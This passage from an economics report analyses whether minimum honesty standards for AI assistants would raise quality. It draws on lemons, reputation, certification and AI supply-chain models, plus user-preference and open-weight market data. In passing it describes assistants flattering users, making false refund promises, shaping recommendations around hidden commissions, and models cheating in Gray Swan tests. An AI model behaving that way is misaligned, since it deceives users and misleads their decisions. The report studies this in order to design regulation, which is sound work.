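The strongest evidence on style comes from Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 128,000 of these comparisons, using another language model to score each answer's accuracy and recording features such as length, tables and tone.

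Users valued accuracy most, so they could evidently see some of it, at least when comparing two answers side by side. But they differed widely in how much they cared about it and in their tastes for style. The researchers then estimated which of ten models would suit each user best, and for 53% of users it was not the model that was best for the average user. When they matched models to both the user and the question, no model was the best match more than 29% of the time, and the chosen models had lower average scores on standard tests than the best single model.

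In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from business use. They find that AI models differ both in overall quality and in the uses they suit, and that no single model dominates across uses. Economic models with only vertical differentiation, such as Ronnen's, therefore leave out an important way in which AI models differ, their suitability for particular uses.

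The sign of the effect depends on how strong these tastes are in Garella's terms, which is harder to say. Demirer and colleagues report that most businesses concentrate on one model, which could indicate strong attachment. But the leading models also change often, so that attachment may not last. Fradkin and colleagues also found that telling a single model about the user's preferences worked about as well as choosing among ten models. If every company can imitate every style, brand tastes will weaken. The market would then move towards the range where a mild floor makes the better firm cut its quality. If style stopped mattering altogether, the market would move towards Ronnen's model, where the better firm raises its quality.

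The number of competitors has also grown. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured concentration among services that run language models by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. This index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is roughly the difference between a market with two equal firms and one with five. A two-firm model fitted the earlier market better than it fits the later one. Scarpa's result becomes more relevant with more firms, though nobody can safely extend it from three firms to five.

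### Would prices and capacity behave as the models assume?

AI companies compete on price. Du finds that the price of a given amount of model output fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that competition replaced technology as the main driver around May 2024. For the cheapest group of models, prices halved about every 13 months. At that rate, quality-adjusted prices would fall by the 12% in the Ronnen example in about ten weeks without any floor, so a fall of that size caused by a floor would be hard to detect. Prices for the most advanced models did not follow the trend, partly because models that reason at length before answering cost far more.

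The evidence on how users respond to prices is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. *State of AI* compares cheap models with expensive ones, which may be better, so its figure probably understates how much people respond when one model's price changes. If the response really is weak, fewer people would start using an assistant after a price cut, or stop after a price rise, than Ronnen's model predicts.

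The risk of exit in the economic models applies most clearly to cheap products. Demirer and colleagues report that open-source AI models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. In Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, open-source models attract the users who value AI least, and companies with closed models respond by cutting their mid-range prices. A floor that removed the open models would eliminate both the cheapest option and the competition that leads to those price cuts. The market could then resemble the single-seller case in Ronnen's model, with better products but fewer users, although several closed models would still compete with each other.

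Companies order chips well before they know how many people will want their products, and many cap how much each user can do. When computing power is scarce, the models of Valletti and Pezzino fit better than Ronnen's, and a floor should bring smaller price cuts or none. When capacity is plentiful, companies can take each other's users quickly and price competition returns. The same floor could therefore affect prices differently from one generation of chips to the next.

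## What changes when users cannot see how honest an assistant is?

When users don't know how good each product is, they pay for the quality they expect, and a minimum standard changes what they expect. Honest companies may then earn more from their honesty. But users who trust the law may check products less, which would give companies less reason to exceed the minimum.

### How hidden quality can empty a market

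In *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad used cars), Akerlof (1970) showed that hidden quality can stop trade altogether. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, both sell at the same price, so owners of the best ones keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, and buyers offer less.

Suppose that the quality of AI assistants ranges evenly from 0 to 1. An assistant of quality *q* costs its maker *q* per user and is worth 1.5*q* to the user, so every assistant is worth selling. But users see only the price. At a price of 0.60, only makers with a quality of 0.60 or less will sell. The average quality on sale is then 0.30, which is worth 0.45 to users, so they won't pay 0.60. If the price drops to 0.45, the average quality falls again. At any price, the average assistant on sale is worth at most three quarters of the price, so nothing sells. As Akerlof points out, dishonesty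 therefore harms the honest businesses it drives out of the market as well as the people who get cheated.

Leland examined whether a floor could solve this problem. Suppose the law bans any quality below *L*. At a price *p*, makers with qualities from *L* to *p* will sell, so the average quality is (*L* + *p*)/2. Users will pay 1.5 times that average, which gives

*p* = 0.75(*L* + *p*), or *p* = 3*L*.

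With a floor of 0.2, the price is 0.60 and assistants of quality 0.2 to 0.6 are on sale. Their makers could always have met the floor, but they return only now because users no longer fear getting something worse than 0.2.

| Floor | Price | Qualities on sale | Average quality | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | None | None | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
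| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1/3 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Total benefit, the assistants' value to users minus the cost of supplying them, would be 0.25 if users could see quality. With a minimum quality of one third, even the best maker sells. Raising the minimum further only removes makers whose assistants are worth more to users than they cost to supply. Average quality still rises as the minimum does, so a regulator who looked only at average quality would set the minimum too high.

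Leland concludes that an industry that sets its own minimum standard is likely to make it too strict. A stricter standard removes competitors and lets the remaining companies charge more. The summary on Healthcare Economist adds that the standard may also be too lenient. For AI, the danger is that the largest companies help write a standard that makers of free open-weight models can't afford to meet.

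Leland's case for a minimum standard also depends on higher prices attracting better sellers. Metzger found that several of Leland's conclusions fail if better sellers have lower opportunity costs. In *Asymmetric Information, Quality, and Regulations*, Macedoni (2021) agrees that a minimum standard brings in better firms, but finds that their higher prices can outweigh the gain in quality.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2017), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, model professions in which the number of skilled people is fixed and charlatans pretend to have the skill. Without regulation, the price is lower because clients know they may get a charlatan. A standard removes charlatans but leaves clients worse off, because the price rises to match the better service and then rises further as fewer sellers compete.

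Which of these models fits AI better depends on how easily honest companies can expand. A company with an honest assistant can serve more users as soon as it has the computing power, so supply is probably less fixed than in medicine. A new company would take much longer to build a competing assistant.

The economists Kleiner and Soltas estimate that occupational licensing in the United States made customers willing to pay more for services, as Leland's argument requires, but that this offset only 80% of the rise in prices. Workers and customers together lost 12% of the benefit these occupations produced.

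### What a reputation costs

In Akerlof's model, buyers can't punish a seller who cheats them. But if users sometimes find out that an assistant has been dishonest, the company that makes it has a reputation to protect. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980) calculates the price an honest company must charge to make its reputation worth protecting.

Suppose an honest assistant costs $15 per user each year and the worst legal one costs $5. A company known for honesty could secretly switch to the worst one and save $10 per user until people noticed. It will stay honest only if it earns a premium that it would lose by cheating. If users always notice after a year and the interest rate is 10%, a premium of $1 is enough, because $1 a year forever is worth $10 today. If users have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing each year, the premium has to be $10, so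 the honest assistant costs $25. The general formula for the premium is

(interest rate ÷ yearly chance of noticing) × (cost of honest assistant − cost of worst legal one).

A minimum standard reduces what a company can save by cheating. If the worst assistant the law allows costs $10 to supply instead of $5, cheating saves only $5, the premium falls to $5, and the honest assistant sells for $20. In Shapiro's model, people who already buy above the minimum keep buying the same quality at a lower price, and some people who couldn't afford the premium before now buy a better product.

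People who wanted the $5 assistant are worse off. For example, someone who values the extra honesty of the $10 assistant at $2 pays $5 more for it and so loses $3. Shapiro proves that even under the best possible minimum standard, some users want a cheaper product than the law allows and others want a stricter law.

Companies with good reputations also lose, because their reputations earn them a smaller premium. In this model, established honest companies would oppose a higher floor, whereas Leland expects the industry to want a floor that is too high. Lobbying by respected AI companies is therefore poor evidence about whether a floor would help users.

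### A floor that every product already meets

In Shapiro's model, a minimum quality standard works by banning the lower-quality product that a cheating seller would switch to. Garella and Petrakis show that a minimum standard can raise quality even when every product on sale already exceeds it.

In the model, two firms sell equally good products. Each user has some chance of seeing a product's true quality, and otherwise assumes the worst. Suppose the chance is 50%, the worst quality users imagine is 0, the products are moderately close substitutes, and an assistant's basic usefulness is 100. Both firms then choose to add 10.9 points of quality and charge 35.2.

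The government then bans any quality below 8. Neither firm has to change anything, but users who had assumed a quality of 0 now assume 8, so each firm can sell more at a higher price. This makes further improvement more profitable, and both firms raise their quality to 11.4 and their price to 36.6. Each firm's improvement still weakens its rival's incentive to improve, as in Garella's earlier model with brand tastes, but the change in users' beliefs outweighs that effect.

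Users who could already see the true quality are worse off, because they pay 1.4 more for an improvement worth 0.4. Garella and Petrakis find that informed users usually lose in this way, but that the expected benefit across all users rises in more than 90% of the cases they consider. It falls only when the products are close substitutes and many users can see their quality.

That expected benefit is based on what users believe when they buy, so part of the gain comes from users losing an unfounded fear. In this example, users' benefit rises by 7% when calculated from their beliefs but falls by about 1% when calculated from the products' true quality. The firms' profits rise by 8%, so although the floor makes the assistants more honest, the firms receive more than the whole gain.

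The effect grows with the number of firms, and a model with many firms fits today's AI market better than a two-firm model. But the effect disappears if nobody can see quality, because a company then earns nothing by exceeding the floor. It also requires uninformed users to underestimate quality. If they think an assistant is better than it is, a legal guarantee of a quality of at least 8 changes nothing.

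*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this assumption. In the experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide themselves or pass the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

When three of the ten systems were bad and people had no information about quality, they used AI too little. When nine were bad, they used it too much, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer was right. So users may be too pessimistic when most assistants are good, and a minimum standard could help by reassuring them. In a market full of bad assistants, the standard would have to help by removing bad products from the market.

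### When certification does better than a floor

Certification also informs users, but it leaves uncertified products on sale. *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed* (Buehler and Schuett, 2014) compares certification with minimum standards in a market with two firms, where higher quality adds to fixed costs and only some buyers can see quality. Without regulation, both firms would earn more if they could commit to higher quality, but uninformed buyers have no reason to believe their promises.

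A floor intensifies competition, as in Ronnen's model, which may deter a second firm from entering. In the earlier example, a weaker firm that also had to spend 0.001 to enter the market would enter without a floor but not with the floor of 0.08.

A certificate lets one firm offer much higher quality than the other, so both can earn more. Buehler and Schuett find that firms will accept a demanding certificate when few buyers are informed. In that case, certification raises total welfare more than a minimum standard does, because it discourages entry less.

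Certification can also make users pay more. Suppose two assistants have qualities of 80 and 40, serving each extra user costs nothing, and users cannot tell the assistants apart. Competition drives both prices to zero, and users get an average quality of 60. A label that reveals the difference lets the better firm charge 22.9 and the weaker one 5.7, according to formulas in *On the Economics of Labels* (Bonroy and Constantatos, 2014). If users' tastes for quality range evenly from 0 to 1, their total benefit net of price falls from 30 to 21.2, although total welfare rises because the firms earn 14.7. The paper uses this effect to explain Baltzer's result that a minimum standard alone does better than a label alone or the two combined.

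That example assumes both firms are already in the market. If entry had a cost, a second firm wouldn't enter a market where competition drives prices to zero. Bonroy and Constantatos describe a model by Roe and Sheldon in which only one firm enters without a label. The label brings in a second firm, and all users gain.

Certification can do harm in other ways. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that it can lower welfare by taking the best products out of the uncertified group, whose quality then falls so far that some good producers leave. In Macedoni's model, it can drive out firms of middling quality. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, shows that professionals may train too much just to earn a certificate. A compulsory minimum level of training can do better when clients can't see how much training each professional has, but if they can see it, the minimum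 helps nobody and hurts some people.

Certification therefore looks better when the market needs new entrants, when users disagree about how much honesty is worth paying for, and when they will read and trust the label. A floor looks better when users ignore labels, when labels would reduce price competition, or when companies would spend heavily on certificates that do little for users. Unlike a label, a floor also protects third parties from assistants whose users are happy with them.

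### Could a floor make users careless?

People may check less when they believe the law protects them. Armstrong (2011), in *Consumer protection policies*, compares them to drivers with car insurance. In *Consumer Protection and the Incentive to Become Informed* (2009), Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou show that a cap on prices can raise the prices people pay. The cap rules out very bad deals, so fewer people shop around, and sellers have less reason to offer very good ones.

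The same could happen with honesty. Suppose bad advice costs users $2 a year with the careful half of assistants and $20 with the careless half. Comparing assistants takes $6 worth of effort. A user who picks at random loses $11 on average, and one who compares loses $8 including the effort, so users compare.

A floor then limits the loss from a careless assistant to $10. Picking at random now costs only $6 on average, so users stop comparing, and careful companies no longer gain customers by being careful. If they cut quality to the legal minimum, every user loses $10, up from $8 before the law. But a stricter floor that limited the loss to $7 would leave users better off even if every company did the minimum.

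This is a serious problem for Garella and Petrakis's optimistic result, which assumes a fixed share of informed users. In the example with a floor of 8, the gain in quality disappears if users' chance of seeing true quality falls from 50% to 48%. A floor well below current quality therefore does little good unless users stay almost as attentive as before.

Evidence that this happens is thin. The clearest case comes from British finance. London Capital & Finance issued bonds worth over £237 million to 11,625 investors before it collapsed in January 2019, according to Private Banker International. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had authorised the company but did not regulate its bond business. The FCA (2023) found that the company's promotions featured the authorisation prominently, which gave the bonds an unmerited "halo effect".

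The case shows that official approval can lead people to trust something the regulator never checked. It doesn't show that investors would have been more careful without the approval, because the company also misled them about the bonds. A similar problem could arise if a model provider passed an honesty test and an application builder then added a hidden commission. The builder could truthfully advertise that the model had passed, and users might assume that the application's recommendations had passed too.

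No experiment appears to have tested whether a legal minimum for honesty makes people check an assistant's answers less. Researchers could run one cheaply by telling some participants, but not others, that an assistant meets a government standard, and recording how often each group checks its answers.

### Which kinds of dishonesty can users detect?

Bonroy and Constantatos distinguish qualities that buyers can see before a purchase, qualities they learn about through use, and credence attributes, which they can't verify even after use. Reputation works for the first two but hardly at all for credence attributes. An assistant's honesty has aspects of all three kinds.

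| Dishonesty | When the user finds out | How an outsider could test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious flattery | Within a few answers | Read the answers |
| A false promise of a refund | When the airline refuses | Compare the answer with the fare rules |
| Mild praise for a bad business plan | Months later, if ever | Present the same plan as a friend's or a rival's |
| A false fact the user never acts on | Probably never | Ask questions with known answers |
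| A recommendation shaped by a hidden commission | Probably never | Repeat the question without the commission, if the company allows it |

Public tests can make several of these visible. Suppose testers in Shapiro's example raise the yearly chance of exposing a cheat from one in ten to one in two. The premium for an honest assistant then falls from $10 to $2, which lowers its price from $25 to $17. Buyers save more than they did under the minimum standard, and the $5 assistant stays on sale for people who want it.

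This works only if users see the results and act on them. In another part of the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people saw an accuracy score for each AI system. Every system with a low score was bad, but a third of the bad systems had high scores. When six of the ten systems were bad, choosing only among high scorers raised the chance of picking a good one from 40% to 67%. People mostly avoided the low scorers, and their results improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

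When nine of the ten were bad, the same score helped much less, because only one in four high scorers was good. A floor based on that score would have removed the systems that people already avoided and left the bad ones with high scores on sale. It would mainly have protected people who ignored the scores.

People also underused good systems even when they had better information. A final group saw enough to identify every good system, but passed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they could have. If people are this cautious with assistants they know to be good, honest companies may gain fewer customers from good test results than the theory predicts.

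Hidden commissions are the hardest case because outside testers usually can't remove the payment to see whether the assistant's answers change. If the yearly chance of exposure is one in a hundred, the premium in Shapiro's example would have to be $100, which hardly anyone would pay. Reputation then fails to keep assistants honest, and so does a minimum standard or certificate that relies on outside tests. A standard or certificate could work if the tester had a legal right to see the company's contracts and run the assistant with and without the payment.

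## What do models of the AI industry itself predict?

The economic models so far treat each assistant as the work of a single company. In practice, a model provider trains a general model and application builders adapt it into products. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* gives the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which built legal assistants by fine-tuning OpenAI's models (training them further on specialised data). Both kinds of company affect how honest an assistant is. If the travel assistant promises a refund that the fare rules prohibit, the provider may have trained the model to please people, or the builder may have failed to supply the rules.

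A minimum standard imposed on one AI company can change what a competitor does. Economists and computer scientists have begun to model this effect, along with how safety standards affect new AI companies. They mostly write about safety in general, and the examples below treat honesty as one part of it.

### How a floor on the builder can lower honesty

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one provider and one builder. The provider moves first and brings the assistant's safety from zero to *s*₀. The builder then raises it to *s*₁. Revenue is *r* for each unit of final safety, and the provider receives a share *d* of it. The payoffs are

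provider: *d* × *r* × *s*₁ − *c*₀ × *s*₀²

builder: (1 − *d*) × *r* × *s*₁ − *c*₁ × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue evenly. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, bringing it to 0.5, and earns 0.1875.

Now the government requires the builder to sell nothing below a safety level of 0.49. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, even though the companies already exceeded this floor. The provider now knows that the builder must reach 0.49 with or without help, so it contributes nothing and earns half of 0.49, or 0.245, at no cost. The builder does all the work and is left with 0.0049, just enough to stay in business.

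With an even split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the drop is largest at the bottom of that range. Below 0.375, the provider would lose more revenue by stopping than it would save.

| Floor | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Builder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on builder | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
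| 0.49 on builder | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on builder | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 on provider, 1 on builder | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict floor on the builder alone does raise safety. The provider then has to contribute something, because otherwise the builder would give up and neither company would earn anything. But the provider contributes only enough to keep the builder in business, and takes all the profit.

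Floors on both companies double safety and leave both better off than without regulation. Each company's work also increases the other's revenue, so both would gain if they kept a promise to contribute 0.5 each. Without a law, the builder would break that promise. Once the provider had contributed 0.5, the builder would earn 0.313 by contributing only 0.25, compared with earning 0.25 if it contributed the full 0.5. The provider can foresee this, so it never makes the deal. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

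They prove that whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue, some floor that applies only to the builder lowers safety. If the provider receives a fifth of the revenue, floors between 0.45 and 0.5 have this effect. If the split stays even but safety work costs the builder four times as much as the provider, safety without regulation is about 0.31, and any floor between about 0.19 and 0.31 lowers it. The second case may be realistic for honesty, because a builder that can only write instructions for a model has limited ability to correct what the provider trained into it.

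Companies might also renegotiate the split when the law changes. In the paper's example with a floor of 0.49, they raise the provider's share to about 88%. The provider then contributes 0.245 instead of nothing, but safety still falls to 0.49. Renegotiation does stop floors below about 0.44 from reducing safety if the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit, because a slightly smaller share for the provider is enough to keep it contributing. The largest drop is then from 0.5 to about 0.44.

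In this model, a standard can backfire only if a provider was already contributing voluntarily, which it does because safer products earn more. Users can't see a hidden commission, so they won't pay extra for an assistant without one, and the provider has little voluntary effort to withdraw. Backfiring is more plausible when a standard covers false statements that users eventually notice.

### Why a second model finds no backfiring

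*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result. In its model, one provider serves several competing builders, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more safety training data. The provider's data helps every agency, but it suits each agency's needs less well than data the agency collects itself.

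Suppose ten agencies each have accident costs of 36 divided by their safety level, and a unit of safety data costs 1. An agency's total cost is lowest at a level of 6. If the provider collects *n* units, it adds √*n* to every agency's level, and the agencies make up the rest. The provider then negotiates a flat fee with each agency, equal to half of what the provider's model saves that agency. Under these assumptions, the provider collects 6.25 units, which adds 2.5 to each agency's level, and each agency adds the other 3.5 itself.

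A floor of 5 on the agencies changes nothing, because they would reach 6 anyway. If the provider cut back, the agencies would make up the difference. A floor of 8 makes each agency add 5.5 instead of 3.5, while the provider contributes as much as before. Tsoy proves that in this model a floor on builders never reduces the provider's investment and sometimes increases it.

Much of the difference comes from when the companies negotiate. In the first model, they fix their shares of the revenue before the provider invests, so once the floor determines the final level of safety, the provider earns the same whether or not it contributes to safety. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates after investing, so it can charge the builder for every cost it has saved it.

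To see how much this matters, suppose we change the first model to match, so that the two companies agree a flat fee after the provider has invested and split the gains evenly. The provider still contributes 0.25. The builder now keeps all the revenue from its own improvements, so it adds 0.5, and safety is 0.75. No floor below 0.75 reduces safety, because a provider that contributed less would leave the builder with higher costs and would receive a smaller fee.

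The AI industry seems closer to Tsoy's version in this respect. Providers usually train a model before most builders have signed up, and they charge for fine-tuning and use instead of taking a share of revenue. But charging by use weakens the result a little, since Tsoy finds that providers invest more under flat fees. And a provider with one public price can't charge each builder exactly what that builder saved. Backfiring therefore looks possible but less general than the first model implies.

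Strict floors still have a cost in Tsoy's model. Suppose that, before accidents and safety data, AI saves each agency 16.

| Floor on agencies | Safety level | Accident cost per agency | Data cost per agency | Each agency's gain from AI after fees | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.00 | 24.8 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 1.75 | 12.3 |
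| 16 | No AI | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A floor of 12 halves the number of accidents and more than halves the provider's profit. At 16, the fees no longer cover the provider's investment, so it leaves and the agencies go back to working without AI. Lower gains could slow adoption well before that point.

Tsoy's model has only one provider. Tsoy argues that with several providers, fees would fall but investment would stay the same, as long as switching between them was hard enough for each to earn something. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and identical builders, and covers only errors that more training data can reduce. It therefore fits the false refund promise well, but not a hidden commission, which earns the builder money and causes no accident that anyone notices.

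In this model, competition leads each builder to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers its costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn with the opposite result for developers racing towards much more powerful AI. The two results are compatible because a travel agency gains little from being first with a careless chatbot, while a developer might gain a great deal from being first with a breakthrough.

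### Which company should a floor bind?

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the provider alone can reduce the total data the industry collects without increasing honesty. The provider in the example collects 6.25 units of data, less than the 25 that would be best for the industry as a whole, because the data helps all ten agencies and the provider gets only half the benefit. If the law required 25 units, the provider's contribution to each agency would rise from 2.5 to 5. Each agency would then cut its own from 3.5 to 1, leaving the safety of the finished product at 6. Together, the agencies would collect 25 fewer units of data, while the provider would collect 18.75 more. Only a requirement above 36 units would make the finished products safer.

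A floor on finished products is therefore the more direct way to raise honesty, but alone it could backfire. In the first model, it can't backfire if the floor is higher than what the companies would have supplied anyway, but a regulator can't easily set a floor that high for every product at once. Laufer and colleagues give an example with one provider and three builders in different fields, where a single floor on the builders lowers safety in two of the three. Adding a floor on the provider prevents the drop. If either model is roughly right, setting floors for both the provider and the builders is safer than setting one for only one of them.

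Which company a standard should apply to also depends on the kind of dishonesty. The provider is best placed to reduce flattery, which may be expensive for a builder to remove. A rule on hidden commissions has to cover the builder's instructions. False statements can come from either company.

Tsoy finds that if the law shifts part of the builders' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and nobody's investment changes. Adding new liability encourages investment but also reduces the profits that pay for it. When safety work can't prevent much of the harm, the second effect is larger and investment falls.

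A floor could also change how builders compete. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* suggests that Ronnen's result, that a floor helps users by lowering prices, may not apply to AI. In its model of one provider and two competing builders, policies that increase price competition can hurt users, because lower prices reduce the return on fine-tuning and builders do less of it. These policies help users only when computing or data preparation is expensive, and computing is getting cheaper. Policies that increase competition on quality always help users in the model, though they reduce builders' profits. Publishing each assistant's honesty score alongside the floor would be one such policy.

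### What a uniform floor does to new companies

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) ask how much data a new company needs to compete with an established one. They assume that the public and regulators watch large AI companies more closely, so a small company can behave worse before its reputation suffers.

In their model, each company decides how much of its training data to devote to safety and how much to performance. The two goals partly conflict, so making an AI model safer reduces its performance somewhat. Users choose the AI model that performs best.

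Suppose the established company has unlimited data, and public pressure makes it devote 20% to safety. Its loss of performance is proportional to the square of that share, or 0.04. A new company under less pressure devotes 10% and loses only 0.01. Its limited data also causes errors, but it can match its rival as long as those errors reduce its performance by no more than 0.03. A finite amount of data is therefore enough to compete with a company that has unlimited data.

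The amount of data a new company needs depends heavily on that gap of 0.03. At a learning rate that other researchers estimated for language models, halving the gap multiplies that amount by about 8 when the gap is wide and by 15 or more when it is narrow.

A uniform floor closes the gap by forcing the new company to devote more of its data to safety. If the floor is 15%, the gap shrinks to 0.0175 and the new company needs roughly 12 times as much data. If the floor is 20% or more, the gap vanishes, and no finite amount of data can match an unlimited supply. Real companies have limited data, so under that floor a new company would need as much as its established rival. Without the floor, it could compete with far less. Over a middle range, if the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only about 8 times as much, and beyond that range it needs hardly any more.

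This advantage exists only because honesty and performance conflict. Users already value accuracy, so a rule against false statements would barely hinder a new company that competes on performance. Flattery is more worrying, because people in several of the experiments preferred the more flattering assistant. A small company free to flatter could attract users whom a larger one had disappointed, and setting the same minimum standard for every company would remove that way into the market.

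The assumption about public pressure is only partly right. Federal investigators and state attorneys general have focused on large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the model that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests came from Google, so a company's size doesn't guarantee that the public holds all its products to a high standard.

Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* argues that safety testing costs too little to concentrate the market, because the real barrier is the cost of training a model. This is a fair point about companies that train their own frontier models, but it doesn't apply to a small builder that adapts an existing model, because that builder doesn't pay for the original training. The argument also doesn't address the advantage in the model above, which would disappear even if tests were free.

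### Exemptions for small companies

Exempting small companies would preserve their advantage but reduce honesty. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom for safety" because new companies succeed by behaving worse than established ones.

The effect of an exemption depends on the exempt companies' share of use. If regulated assistants score 80 for honesty and exempt ones score 60, the use-weighted average is 79 when exempt companies have 5% of use and 74 when they have 30%. In the model, every user eventually moves to the better-performing newcomer, so a permanent exemption could leave the minimum standard with no effect.

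An exemption therefore needs to end as a company grows. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, imposes stricter duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. Some AI rules instead impose them on companies that use a lot of computing power in training. The number of users is a better threshold for honesty standards, since a company can reach millions of people with a model it barely trained. Either threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, but a regulator could weaken that incentive by tightening the minimum standard in stages. The industry model doesn't show whether a company would survive once its exemption ended.

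Subsidies are an alternative that doesn't permit lower honesty. In the travel agency example, halving the cost of safety data would lead the agencies to choose a level of about 8.5 instead of 6, without any floor. A regulator could get a similar effect by publishing training examples and free practice tests, though published tests are easier to train for.

The EU's AI Act gives some exemptions to open-source models. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note that the definition of an open-source model remains ambiguous, and study how different definitions and penalties would affect companies' decisions to release their models. They find that the best policy depends on how well the model initially performs. A minimum honesty standard with the same exemptions would give providers a new reason to release models openly, because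 doing so would let them avoid the standard.

### Open-weight and foreign assistants

Minimum honesty standards can't improve assistants they don't reach, and the most important examples are open-weight models. Most major open-weight models released since 2025 have come from Chinese companies, according to a timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

Open-weight models are good enough to be a real alternative to proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. The gap varies with the task, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on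 cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity.

The gap in conduct looks wider than the gap in ability. In Gray Swan's tests, the open-weight models cheated at least four times as often as the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. A user who switched from one of those to an open-weight model would lose a few months of progress in ability and perhaps much more in honesty, but would notice the loss of ability more easily. Users who switched from the worst proprietary models would lose nothing on this measure of honesty.

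A floor on finished products would still cover many open-weight models. A travel agency that sells an assistant to the public would have to meet the same standard whether it rented a model from OpenAI or downloaded one from Moonshot. A floor on providers alone would not cover the agency if it chose the downloaded model, and could encourage that choice by making rented models more expensive. This is another reason to apply the floor to builders such as the agency. But a regulator would struggle to reach people who run a model on their own computers, or who use a foreign website that ignores the law.

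In Tsoy's model, open-weight models lower providers' fees just by being available, without changing how much anyone invests in safety. If builders switch to them, they lose the benefit of the provider's safety data. The travel agencies would still aim for a level of 6, but each would have to add 5 itself instead of 3.5. Safety would fall in a market where the provider had been doing more than the builders would choose to do themselves.

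Businesses seem willing to use open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs these models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day by August. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for developers at the end of March. The two figures are from different months and are weak evidence about ordinary users of ChatGPT.

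There is no good evidence on how easily consumers would switch. They could open a foreign website in a minute, but running a capable model at home requires equipment and some skill. Habit probably holds many people back, and the protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o suggest that some become attached to one assistant. But if an unpopular standard changed that assistant, their attachment could become a reason to leave.

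It is possible to calculate how many people could leave before a floor did more harm than good. Suppose everyone uses regulated assistants with an average honesty of 60, and those who leave are typical users. The population average stays above 60 as long as the share who leave is smaller than

(gain in the regulated average) ÷ (new regulated average − unregulated score).

| Regulated average after the floor | Unregulated score 50 | Unregulated score 40 | Unregulated score 20 |
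|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 65 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 70 | 50% | 33% | 20% |

If a minimum standard raises assistants' scores by only one point, losing a very small share of users to lower-scoring assistants would cancel the gain, so a weak rule that annoys users is a poor choice. With a ten-point gain, a third of users could switch to assistants scoring 40 before the population average fell below its starting level.

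How many users would leave for assistants outside the standard depends on what it forbids. A limit on false statements gives users little reason to leave, since most want accurate answers. So does a ban on hidden commissions, which users never saw, although some might leave if the assistant began to charge for advice that used to be free. A limit on flattery would probably drive away the most users, because many people like flattery and can easily find it elsewhere. Those who left would tend to be the people who enjoy it most, and the standard would no longer protect them.

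## Did floors in other markets raise quality or drive sellers out?

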